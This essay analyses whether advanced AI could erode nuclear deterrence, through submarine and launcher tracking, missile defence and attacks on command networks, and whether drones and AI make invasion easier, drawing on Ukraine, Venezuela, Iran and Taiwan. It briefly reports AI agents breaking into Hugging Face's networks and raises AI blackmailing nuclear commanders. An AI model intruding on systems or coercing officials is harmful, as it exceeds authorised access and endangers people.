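AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little on their own. Sonar might pick up a possible engine noise, a magnetic sensor a disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite a slight wake on the surface. A machine-learning system could compare these signals across thousands of sensors and send underwater drones to investigate. But software can only interpret a signal that reaches a sensor. A hull's magnetic disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so at twice the distance it is about an eighth as strong. The attacker would therefore need an enormous number of sensors or drones, some of them in waters that the enemy patrols.

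The defender could also respond by jamming the sensors, feeding them false data or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could keep their submarines close to home and use the same sensors and drones to protect them. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) accepts that the relevant technologies are steadily improving but notes that they can protect submarines as well as threaten them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

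The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that a rival's submarines would stay hidden. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. The Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, even though its survival might have depended on it. American submarines have direct access to two oceans, so a breakthrough in tracking would probably threaten China and Russia sooner than the United States.

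Fearon repeats a suggestion that states could move their submarines to large lakes, where enemy ships cannot follow. Lake Superior and Lake Baikal might be suitable. Qinghai, the lake proposed for China, is only about 30 metres deep, which is very shallow for a large missile submarine.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks, which crews can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night. Air forces have found such vehicles very hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses as his example of overwhelming technological superiority, coalition aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

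Sensors have improved greatly since then, and AI is better suited to finding missile launchers than to finding submarines. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It also has pictures of many launchers, because China drives them through Beijing in parades. Engineers could use these pictures to train software to recognise the vehicles, which would shrink the area the attacker has to search.

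The attacker would still have to hit a moving target. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, it covers about 50 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 25 warheads for each launcher. If the attacker could learn the launcher's position five minutes before impact and steer a warhead towards it, one would be enough. Better tracking is therefore worth much more to a state that also has missiles based nearby or warheads it can redirect in flight.

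Defenders have cheap ways to make mobile missile launchers harder to track. They can cover roads with netting, build decoys, and drive the launchers faster or move them more often. In a war, they could also attack the enemy's satellites. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these measures need little technology, so a country would not need AI as good as its enemy's to protect its launchers.

AI could also help a defender deceive an attacker. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" rather than reveal everything on the battlefield. A defender could use it to work out which patterns of movement, radio traffic and fake vehicles would best mislead the other side's software. In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist also argues that it may be impossible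 for any computer to combine the sensor data needed for a successful first strike. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

### Stopping the missiles

An attacker whose strike missed some of its rival's nuclear weapons might try to shoot them down after launch. It would have less than half an hour to detect the launches, predict the paths of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. The United States could probably stop a single intercontinental missile, but a large salvo is much harder to stop. A defence would need a 99.3 per cent chance of stopping each warhead to have an even chance of stopping all 100 in a salvo.

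Decoys make warheads harder to intercept. In space there is no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and it costs far less than the interceptor that might be wasted on it. AI could help tell them apart, but it would need good data on how enemy decoys behave, and rivals have good reason to hide that data or stage misleading missile tests. AI might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors, which would reduce the attacker's cost advantage.

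Winter-Levy says American officials are discussing a missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even that system might stop only North Korea's missiles, not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

A missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. He compares this to drug smuggling, which rich countries have never stopped. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia for an attack in 2025. But a government that hid bombs abroad would risk losing them or starting the war it feared, so few would do this while their missiles still worked.

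### Cutting commanders off from their weapons

An attacker could try to block a rival's order to fire its missiles instead of finding the missiles themselves. The American nuclear command network consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have made such networks especially vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten them, and he thinks the outcome of such attacks is unusually hard to predict.

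AI can already break into real computer networks, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Nuclear command networks are much harder to attack. Governments keep large parts of them physically separate from other networks, use different software for different links and can fall back on older equipment. An intruder would also have to stay hidden for months or years, and a government that found one might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

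Even a successful cyberattack would probably give the attacker only a limited time to destroy the defender's weapons or overthrow its government before the defender could repair its networks. Some forces could also retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the captain would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead.

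Fearon admits he has no answer to the possibility that an AI could blackmail or brainwash the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in a world where AI could do that.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker would have to destroy many targets at almost the same moment, and small chances of failure add up. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of a rival's ten submarines at sea. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. If the rival also has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance against each, the chance of destroying all the launchers is about 37 per cent, and the chance of destroying every submarine and every launcher is only about 22 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying the ten submarines alone, the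 attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

The average of half a surviving submarine is misleading because each boat either survives or is destroyed. If each boat carries 50 warheads, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of facing none and a 40 per cent chance of facing 50 or more. A missile shield that stopped nine in ten warheads would still let about five through from a single surviving boat.

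These figures assume that the result against one boat does not affect the chances against the others. That is unlikely, because the attacker would use the same software and weapons against all ten boats, and the boats may share a design. The table shows how much this could change the figures.

| Assumption about the ten submarines | Chance of destroying all ten | If the attack falls short |
|---|---|---|
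| The attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance against each | 60 per cent | Usually one survives |
| The attacker's system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails completely | 95 per cent | All ten survive |
| A weakness that the submarines share raises the chance against each to 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | Almost always one survives |
| A countermeasure lowers the chance against each to 80 per cent | 11 per cent | Usually one to three survive |

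In the second case the attacker still has a 95 per cent chance against any one submarine, but it fails against all of them or none. This makes complete success more likely and failure much worse. The US Navy had a shared failure of this kind in the Second World War, when its Mark 14 torpedoes ran too deep and often did not explode properly. The navy had done little live testing before the war and took more than a year to correct the faults.

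A defender's forces could also realistically share a weakness. The American naval officer John Walker and his accomplices sold the Soviet Union the keys to US naval codes for about 17 years. An AI that found a comparable flaw in a rival's codes, or in the sound of its submarines' pumps, might expose the whole fleet at once. Multiplying the probabilities of success against each target as if they were independent can therefore make a disarming strike look harder than it is.

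But the attacker would not know which row of the table described its situation. If it thought the shared weakness and the countermeasure were equally likely, its overall chance of success would be about 55 per cent. Fearon argues that AI could not reliably estimate the odds of an attack that has thousands of uncertain steps and cannot be realistically tested. He is mostly right, though a navy could test part of the attack. It could predict where and when a rival's submarines would return to port, and check those predictions over several years. But it could not rehearse sinking all of them within minutes, or learn in advance how their crews would behave in a war.

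Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. That doubt is reasonable, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis more than their own judgement. A system that reports a wrong answer with high confidence would be more dangerous than one that reports it has lost track of a submarine.

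How much retaliation an attacker can bear is a political question. Most academic theorists of nuclear deterrence think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of *damage limitation*, which has long been US policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state able to limit its losses could make more believable threats. If they are right, AI could give a state more power over its rivals long before a perfect strike became possible. This would not be absolute advantage, because a rival could still destroy some of the attacker's cities.

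### How long a lead in AI would last

Most of the countermeasures take time, so a breakthrough could still create a period in which a strike might work. Winter-Levy compares how fast a lead in AI becomes a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. Such a period occurs if the advantage develops faster than the adaptation, either because AI is improving very quickly or because the other government is slow.

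Aschenbrenner expects AI to advance very quickly. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate human-level systems from far superior ones. Suppose, for example, that some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. A country that is six months ahead then has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, or a factor of 64.

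This example shows that a short lead could become very large, but it assumes that the rival stays six months behind and that nothing else slows research. If the American lead over China is only several months, the minimum Anthropic gave, China could erase much of it by stealing models, though it would still need enough chips to run them. Automated research may help whoever is ahead, but the gap need not grow if rivals automate their research too.

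A country must also turn ideas into weapons. If the leader's AI designed a perfect ocean surveillance network in a month, but factories and ships needed three years to build it, a rival six months behind could have equally good AI for most of that time and use it to work on countermeasures. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and field the systems needed for a disarming strike. But for a country to do this within a lead of a few months, AI would have to speed up mining, manufacturing, testing and training as well as research.

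Past military programmes have moved at very different speeds. The United States gave the Polaris submarine missile very high priority, starting work in late 1956 and sending the first armed submarine on patrol in November 1960. It began deploying its current interceptors against intercontinental missiles in 2004 and had only 44 of them 20 years later. Robots and automated factories might work faster than even the Polaris programme did, but nobody has shown that they could build a worldwide military system in months.

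Rivals would also notice much of this work, such as sensors going into the ocean or interceptors arriving at new bases, and would start to respond before the system was complete. But software that finds launchers in satellite images the attacker already collects could be installed quickly, and rivals might never learn that it existed. AI is therefore most likely to give an attacker a sudden, temporary advantage against mobile launchers and command networks. A state that relies mainly on submarines would have more warning.

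Even then, the attacker's own government might be too slow. Officers would have to check the software, rewrite their plans and coordinate thousands of steps without alerting the enemy. Winter-Levy expects these institutional delays to outlast many of the technical ones. But he and Lalwani accept that very fast improvement in AI could change their conclusions, and they want governments to watch for it.

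Fearon is more confident than they are. He does not think AI will let any state escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, as long as its rival arranges its forces well. But rivals may not always do so. The Soviet Union left its submarines easier to track than they had to be, and China's new silos may have made its arsenal look safer than it is. Fearon is probably right about Russia and the United States, which have large and varied forces. His argument is weaker for China, at least for the next few years, and weaker still for North Korea.

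### Inventions that nobody has thought of

People who expect superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence can reply that these obstacles all concern known methods, and don't rule out a new one that a mind far better than ours might find. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from splitting atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

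Fearon compares this way of arguing to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. Whenever someone describes a defence, the other side of the debate can imagine an AI that defeats it. Isolating the command network would not help if the AI could brainwash the people who run it, nor would smuggling bombs past a missile shield if it could detect every smuggler.

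He suggests some limits that would apply to any AI. It could not break the laws of physics. If a general chose a route of attack by tossing coins in private, it could not know the result before the order went out. It also could not predict exactly how a war would develop, because it would lack most of the information it needed. Randomness is especially useful to a defender, who can use it to decide where a submarine patrols or when a launcher moves. But it only prevents prediction, so it does not protect a submarine that the attacker can see.

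The possibility of unknown inventions is a good reason not to put the chance of a disarming strike at zero. It is also a good reason to monitor AI research and look for weaknesses in nuclear forces before someone else finds them. But the possibility alone is no basis for estimating how likely such an invention is. An unknown invention might also help the defender, for example by making submarines quieter or decoys more convincing. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could make nuclear weapons more likely to survive an attack.

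It also does not support racing to build superintelligence first. Fearon argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, no checks could make it safe to trust even one's own government with it. The rational response would be to stop everyone from building it.

Nuclear-armed states can partly protect themselves against an invention that could disarm them, even without knowing what it would be. If they keep several kinds of nuclear force, each hidden or protected in a different way, a single discovery is unlikely to let a rival disarm them.

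## Whether AI makes invasion easier

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many of them have no nuclear-armed ally either. Their main protection from a larger neighbour is the difficulty of invading and occupying a country. In 2026 Russia's army barely advanced in Ukraine despite outnumbering the defenders, while American forces seized the president of Venezuela in a single night. These were very different kinds of attack, and AI may make one easier and the other harder.

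### Invasion and smaller attacks

An invader has to take land and keep it, while raiders only have to get in, do their work and leave. In an air campaign, the attacker destroys targets from a distance and may never send soldiers, as when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 until its army left Kosovo. A raid or an air campaign can remove a foreign leader, but the leader's deputies may carry on governing.

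The offence-defence balance is easiest to measure for invasions. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory with what the defender has spent. If a country has spent $1 billion on its defences and an invader must spend $3 billion to break them, the ratio is three to one, which favours the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that other writers use the term for the damage an attack does or for how easily one state can coerce another. Because the definitions differ, drones can favour both the defender in a fight over land and the attacker in the bombing of cities.

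### What AI changes at each stage

Invaders usually hope to attack by surprise, and AI makes a large build-up harder to hide. American intelligence agencies saw Russia massing troops around Ukraine months before February 2022, and software can now search far more satellite images than analysts could then. But seeing an army does not reveal what its government has decided, and many people who knew about the build-up still did not expect an invasion. Smaller surprise attacks also remain possible. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and took hundreds of square kilometres within days, although both sides had drones watching the border.

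The invader then tries to destroy air defences, command posts and airfields. AI probably helps an attacker most at this stage. Many of these targets do not move, so an attacker can spend years locating them and strike them all in the first hours. This stage requires searching intelligence and attacking computer networks, and armed forces already use AI for both. A defender that keeps its launchers and drones mobile loses much less.

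The invader must then move and supply its army, which exposes it more than anything else it does. Trucks and ships have to travel every day along routes the defender knows. AI can help plan convoys, and robots can carry ammunition over the last few kilometres, but cheap drones can attack the same routes. In Kursk, Russian drones made Ukraine's main supply road so dangerous that Ukrainian troops struggled to use it, and by spring 2025 Ukraine had lost nearly all the land it had taken there.

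Drones make it easier to hold ground than to take it, because soldiers who stay under cover are harder to find than soldiers who move. This can also help an invader. Once it has seized a strip of land, it can use drones to defend it, and the country it attacked must advance to take the land back. Cheap drones could therefore make a quick, small land grab more tempting, even if they make it harder to conquer a whole country.

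Finally, a conqueror has to govern people who don't want it there. In 1995 the RAND analyst James Quinlivan found that difficult occupations had needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Taiwan, with 23 million people, that would mean 460,000. AI might reduce this number by recognising faces, translating conversations and searching phone records for signs of resistance. Chinese police in Xinjiang already use software that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out people for investigation.

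But China controlled Xinjiang long before it introduced the software there, so Xinjiang is weak evidence of how well such methods would work straight after a conquest. The methods also rely on cameras, phones and official records, so a modern city is much easier to watch than a mountain village. If AI halved Quinlivan's figure, an occupier of Taiwan would still need 230,000 people, and the resistance could attack some of them with its own drones.

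### Why more weapons can help the attacker and then the defender

AI will probably let both sides field more drones and find more software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that the balance can shift even when attacker and defender increase their effort in the same proportion. In their analysis, this growth helps the attacker while forces are small and the defender once forces are large.

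Their model of an invasion has a front with several places where the attacker might try to break through. The defender does not know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few. Defenders have an advantage in each local battle because troops behind cover are safer than advancing troops, so the attacker needs a larger force wherever it attacks. But only so many soldiers can fight in one place before they get in each other's way.

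Suppose the front has ten sectors, each side can use at most 10,000 soldiers in a sector, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the same proportions to illustrate their model. If each army has 10,000 soldiers, the defender puts 1,000 in each sector. The attacker sends all 10,000 into one sector, loses 2,000 and gets 8,000 through. The table shows what happens as both armies grow equally.

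| Size of each army | Defenders in each sector | Sectors attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

At first, a bigger army lets the attacker overrun more sectors. But the attacker cannot put more than 10,000 soldiers into any one sector, while the defender can keep strengthening all of them, so the attacker can no longer break through once each sector has 5,000 defenders.

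In 1944 the Allies landed in Normandy after a long campaign of deception that made the German army guard much more of the coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe think Germany could have comfortably defended all the likely landing places if both sides' forces had been far larger. They also think the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland if both sides' forces had been far smaller.

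The number of places to guard matters as much as the size of the armies. In this example, the defender needs 50,000 soldiers to close ten sectors but only 25,000 to close five. A country with only a few beaches suitable for landing should therefore reach safety sooner than one with a thousand kilometres of open border.

Their cyber model works in much the same way. A *zero day* is a software flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them at random and the defender enough to find *D*, the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero days. In a system with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days if each side makes enough effort to find one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten.

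Better tools for finding software flaws could help attackers for a while before they help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender benefits sooner if both sides' automated tools tend to find the same flaws, because it will already have fixed more of the flaws the attacker finds. The defender also has to find flaws faster than software companies introduce new ones.

With missiles, by contrast, the attacker seems to keep gaining as both sides' forces grow. Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping one missile, and every missile that gets past hits its target. If ten missiles face ten interceptors, three get through on average. If 100 face 100, about 30 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the air with enough interceptors to stop this increase, because the interceptors would interfere with each other.

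As both sides buy more drones for swarm warfare, the advantage could eventually pass to the defender or stay with the attacker. Defending drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might block every path to a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but "far from certain". If it isn't possible, swarms would keep helping those who attack ships, airfields and power stations, however many drones the defender bought.

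All this assumes that the defender keeps up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect their cyber defences. In the example with ten sectors, if the attacker grows to 50,000 soldiers and the defender stays at 10,000, 40,000 attackers break through instead of none. In the cyber example, an attacker that puts in ten units of effort against the defender's one can expect nine zero days.

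A modest shift towards attack could also be worse than a large one. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are best off when defence has a strong advantage, because they can keep the peace with small forces. When attack has a strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. States do worst in between, where they need large forces to deter an attack and any war is big and long. If AI moves a region from easy defence into that middle range, its countries could be much worse off even though invasion is still difficult.

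### Drones and the pace of advance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence on what large numbers of drones do to an invasion. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, estimates that Russia gained about 400 square kilometres of Ukraine a month in 2025. From January to October 2026 it gained only about 12 square kilometres a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026). In October Russia lost 27 square kilometres more than it took, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). In November it made a net gain of about 20 square kilometres, according to ISW figures in Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026).

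Groups sometimes disagree on such figures. CSIS estimated that Russia had a net loss of about 400 square kilometres in April and May, according to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026). AFP used ISW's data to calculate an average monthly gain of about 10.5 square kilometres since May, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. These figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because the two groups differ in how they count land that Russian soldiers have entered but do not control. By either estimate, the Russian advance nearly stopped in 2026.

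The Russian advance was slow even before that. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* (2026) puts it at just under 50 kilometres from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk between February 2024 and January 2026. That is about 70 metres a day, slower than the Allied advance at the Somme in 1916.

Soldiers near the front in Ukraine now struggle to move without a drone seeing them. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that this "kill zone" was 20 kilometres deep and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in its assaults, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or seriously wounded that month, and attributed about 70 per cent of them to drones.

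Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate these numbers, and outsiders cannot check the totals. But *Ten casualties to one, by a NATO official's count* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that a senior NATO official told Bloomberg that up to 28,000 Russian soldiers died in September, so Western governments also believe the losses are very high.

George Barros, an analyst at ISW, attributes Russia's much worse performance in 2026 to Ukraine's new ability to hit supply routes well behind the front. Drones alone do not explain it, since both armies already had huge numbers of them in 2025. That year, Russian trucks could drive to within about 20 miles of the fighting with little risk of attack. A year later, drones had left front-line units short of ammunition and made it harder to bring up more men. Supply was the weak point of Russia's invasion, as it had been of Ukraine's in Kursk.

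Russia also faced heavy fortifications in the cities it wanted most, and Critical Threats reports that the Russian army was recruiting fewer soldiers than it lost. Better drones were probably a major cause of the failure, but the war cannot show how Russia would have done with the same drones against weaker fortifications.

Attackers can still succeed against drones if they prepare carefully. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian drones struck Russian supply lines near the town of Lyman. When the ground attack began in September, Ukrainian forces targeted the Russian drone pilots, which let armoured vehicles advance as they had not done since early in the war. The Ukrainian general in charge, Andriy Biletskiy, said his troops had retaken 107 square miles by mid-October. Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr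 Zelensky claimed another operation, around Oleksandrivka, had recovered 875 square kilometres since January.

Barros warns that the unit at Lyman was one of Ukraine's best and was well resourced. But the method could spread. If an army can reliably blind the other side's drone pilots for a few days, the advantage drones now give the defender could shrink quickly.

The war in Ukraine is also better evidence about drones than about AI, because people still steer most of the drones there. AI helps some drones keep following a target after jamming cuts the radio link, and helps staff search video for vehicles and troops. More capable AI could let one person direct hundreds of drones. Both armies would benefit, but an attacker might benefit more, because its drones have to fly further from their pilots and into heavier jamming.

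### Whether machines make war cheaper to start

Governments usually suffer politically when soldiers they send abroad are killed. If machines did the fighting, leaders might start wars they would otherwise avoid. National security experts who spoke to Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for *AI and International Security* (2026) feared that AI would make war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal, though this is their informed opinion rather than a research finding.

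Research on public opinion partly supports the idea that AI could make invasion easier by putting fewer soldiers at risk. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. Later work by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler suggests that Americans will tolerate considerable losses if they expect to win. In survey experiments, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that people were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. But governments have had cruise missiles and bombers for decades, so drones often replace weapons that already put few soldiers at risk.

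Machines can also make it easier not to fight. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike in response and then called it off, saying that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in war games retaliated less severely for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

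Dictators may care less about casualties, but Russia's conduct of the war in Ukraine suggests that they still care. By Ukraine's count, more than 1.5 million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded by July 2026, and Russia kept fighting. Yet its government avoided a second nationwide mobilisation and relied on high pay, recruitment quotas and foreign volunteers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). With an army of robots, a government like Russia's would not need to recruit so many soldiers.

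The usual reply is that the defender gets the same machines. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of its military, claimed to have killed or wounded 50,289 Russians in autumn 2026 while losing 82 of their own soldiers, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). They estimated the cost at about $1,050 per Russian casualty. Even if the true figures are several times worse for Ukraine, its drone units added to Russia's losses in the invasion at little risk to their own soldiers.

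This reply works as long as the invader still needs people to take and hold ground. If robots could do that too, the invader would mostly use up money and factory output instead of soldiers, and the richer side could keep attacking for longer. The defender's drones would still destroy the machines, but fewer of the invader's soldiers would die, so its public would be less likely to turn against the war. No army is close to holding a foreign city with robots alone, so for now machines reduce the political risk of air strikes more than that of conquest.

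### What AI did in Venezuela and Iran

The United States attacked Venezuela and Iran in early 2026 but did not try to occupy either country. On 3 January, American aircraft struck targets in Venezuela while special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York. No Americans died in the operation. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran chose a successor within two weeks and fired missiles and drones at American bases and at its neighbours.

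American officials have confirmed only part of what AI did. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said his staff were using several AI tools against Iran to search large amounts of data, and that humans made the final decisions about what to shoot. He did not say which targets the tools had helped to find, or how often they were wrong.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in February that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation against Maduro, and later that they had used it in the Iran campaign to make intelligence assessments and identify targets. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), which carried China's protest, refers only to "reports" that the US military used AI extensively in Venezuela and Iran, and does not independently confirm them.

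We can be fairly confident that the US military used AI against Iran, and less confident that it did so in Venezuela. Nobody has shown publicly that either operation would have failed without AI. The United States overthrew Manuel Noriega in Panama in 1989 with about 27,000 troops and no modern AI, and killed many insurgent leaders from the air in the following decades. In Caracas, stealthy aircraft, long rehearsal and good human intelligence may have mattered more than software.

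Still, AI should help most in operations like these, because commanders needed to find a few people and air defences at a particular moment and did not need to hold land afterwards. If AI made the operations faster or more likely to succeed, other leaders without strong air defences have reason to worry. But removing a leader did not give the United States control of Iran, and any influence it gained in Venezuela came from pressure on the people who stayed in power.

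### A war over Taiwan

Unlike the war in Ukraine, an invasion of Taiwan would require Chinese troops to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea in ships, without cover, and then land on one of fairly few suitable beaches. American planners want to exploit this exposure. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" of drones in the air, on the water and below it. This would delay an invasion for about a month while other American forces arrived.

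The plan depends on having enough drones in the right place. In 2023, the US Department of Defense's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Many small drones cannot fly from Guam or Japan to the strait. Western countries have supplied Ukraine by road and rail, but a Chinese blockade could cut Taiwan off in the first days, so most of its drones would have to be on the island already. In 2025, Taiwan's defence ministry planned to buy nearly 50,000 drones over the following two years. By comparison, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces flew more than 435,000 strike missions in three months.

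Chinese planners expect unmanned systems to help them too. Chinese military writers describe swarms that would wear out air defences before crewed aircraft came within range. The People's Liberation Army has converted old J-6 fighters into drones, which could arrive in large numbers and tempt Taiwan to fire expensive missiles at them. It has also built barges with long folding piers, which could let ships unload where there is no harbour. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the barges would give Taiwan more places to guard and force it to spread its troops more thinly.

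China's greater manufacturing capacity would help it in a long war. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argued that China had the larger and more varied drone fleet, and that Taiwan and the United States needed to catch up. Even with more drones, China would still have to move tens of thousands of soldiers, and then their food, fuel and ammunition, across the Taiwan Strait, where the defenders could attack them for weeks.

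If China attempted a landing, AI therefore seems more likely to help Taiwan than China, provided Taiwan has stocked enough drones and can keep them working under heavy bombardment. Neither side has tested this in war. AI looks less favourable for Taiwan in a blockade, because China could use drones to watch and threaten merchant ships without landing troops, and Taiwan would have to break through the blockade to be resupplied.

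### States with weak defences

Ukraine had a large army, engineers, its own drone companies and tens of billions of dollars in foreign aid. Many countries have none of these and may not be able to stop an invader in the same way. They are closer to the defender in the example above, whose army stays at 10,000 soldiers while the attacker's grows to 50,000.

In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian air defences, tanks and artillery. Much of this equipment was Soviet and had little chance of detecting small aircraft. In 44 days Azerbaijan retook a large part of the territory it had lost in the 1990s, though its infantry still had to climb through forests and gorges to capture the key town of Shusha. The land was legally Azerbaijan's, so this was not an invasion of a foreign state, but the same weapons would presumably work as well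 in an invasion.

Poor countries can buy drones as well. In late 2021, rebels from the Tigray region were advancing towards Addis Ababa, and the Ethiopian government stopped them partly with imported drones. But its foreign suppliers could have refused to sell. A small state that buys its drones and software from one great power may be unable to use them against that power or its allies.

A military also has to be able to use the equipment it buys. Former US navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on a military depends less on the technology than on how well the military absorbs it. A country with few technicians and no experience of electronic warfare might receive 10,000 drones and lose most of them to jamming in the first week.

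Beating a weak army has rarely been the hardest part of a conquest, however. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Kabul in about five weeks in 2001, but the Taliban returned 20 years later. AI would make the initial victory even easier for an attacker. It is much less clear whether AI would have changed what followed in Afghanistan, because most Afghans lived in villages with few cameras or digital records for it to analyze.

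The table gives a rough judgement of how present AI and drones change the prospects of each kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Against a state with modern defences and many drones | Against a state with weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Conquering the whole country | Harder, mainly because drones can hit supply lines | Easier to defeat the army; little evidence that occupation is easier |
| Seizing a small area quickly | Risky to attempt, but easier to hold once taken | Easier to take and to hold |
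| Bombing from the air | Somewhat easier, because AI finds targets faster | Much easier |
| Capturing or killing a leader | Probably somewhat easier, but still very risky | Easier, though the regime may survive |
| Blockading an island or port | Uncertain, since both sides can threaten ships | Easier |

The entries for air attacks and leaders are based mostly on what AI is good at, since neither Venezuela nor Iran allows a clear comparison with and without it. The entry for conquering a well-armed country is based on Ukraine, where the defender kept up with the invader's technology for years. If one side had AI a generation ahead, it might be able to blind the other's drones along a whole front, as Ukraine did briefly near Lyman. Conquering a well-armed country could then belong in the right-hand column.

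## Whether seeking advantage leads to an arms race and war

If a country could conquer a well-armed neighbour by getting a generation ahead in AI, the neighbour would have good reason to respond before that happened. It might build more weapons, negotiate or attack first. Governments have faced this choice with many earlier weapons, and political scientists still disagree about how often arming leads to war.

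### When arming provokes and when it protects

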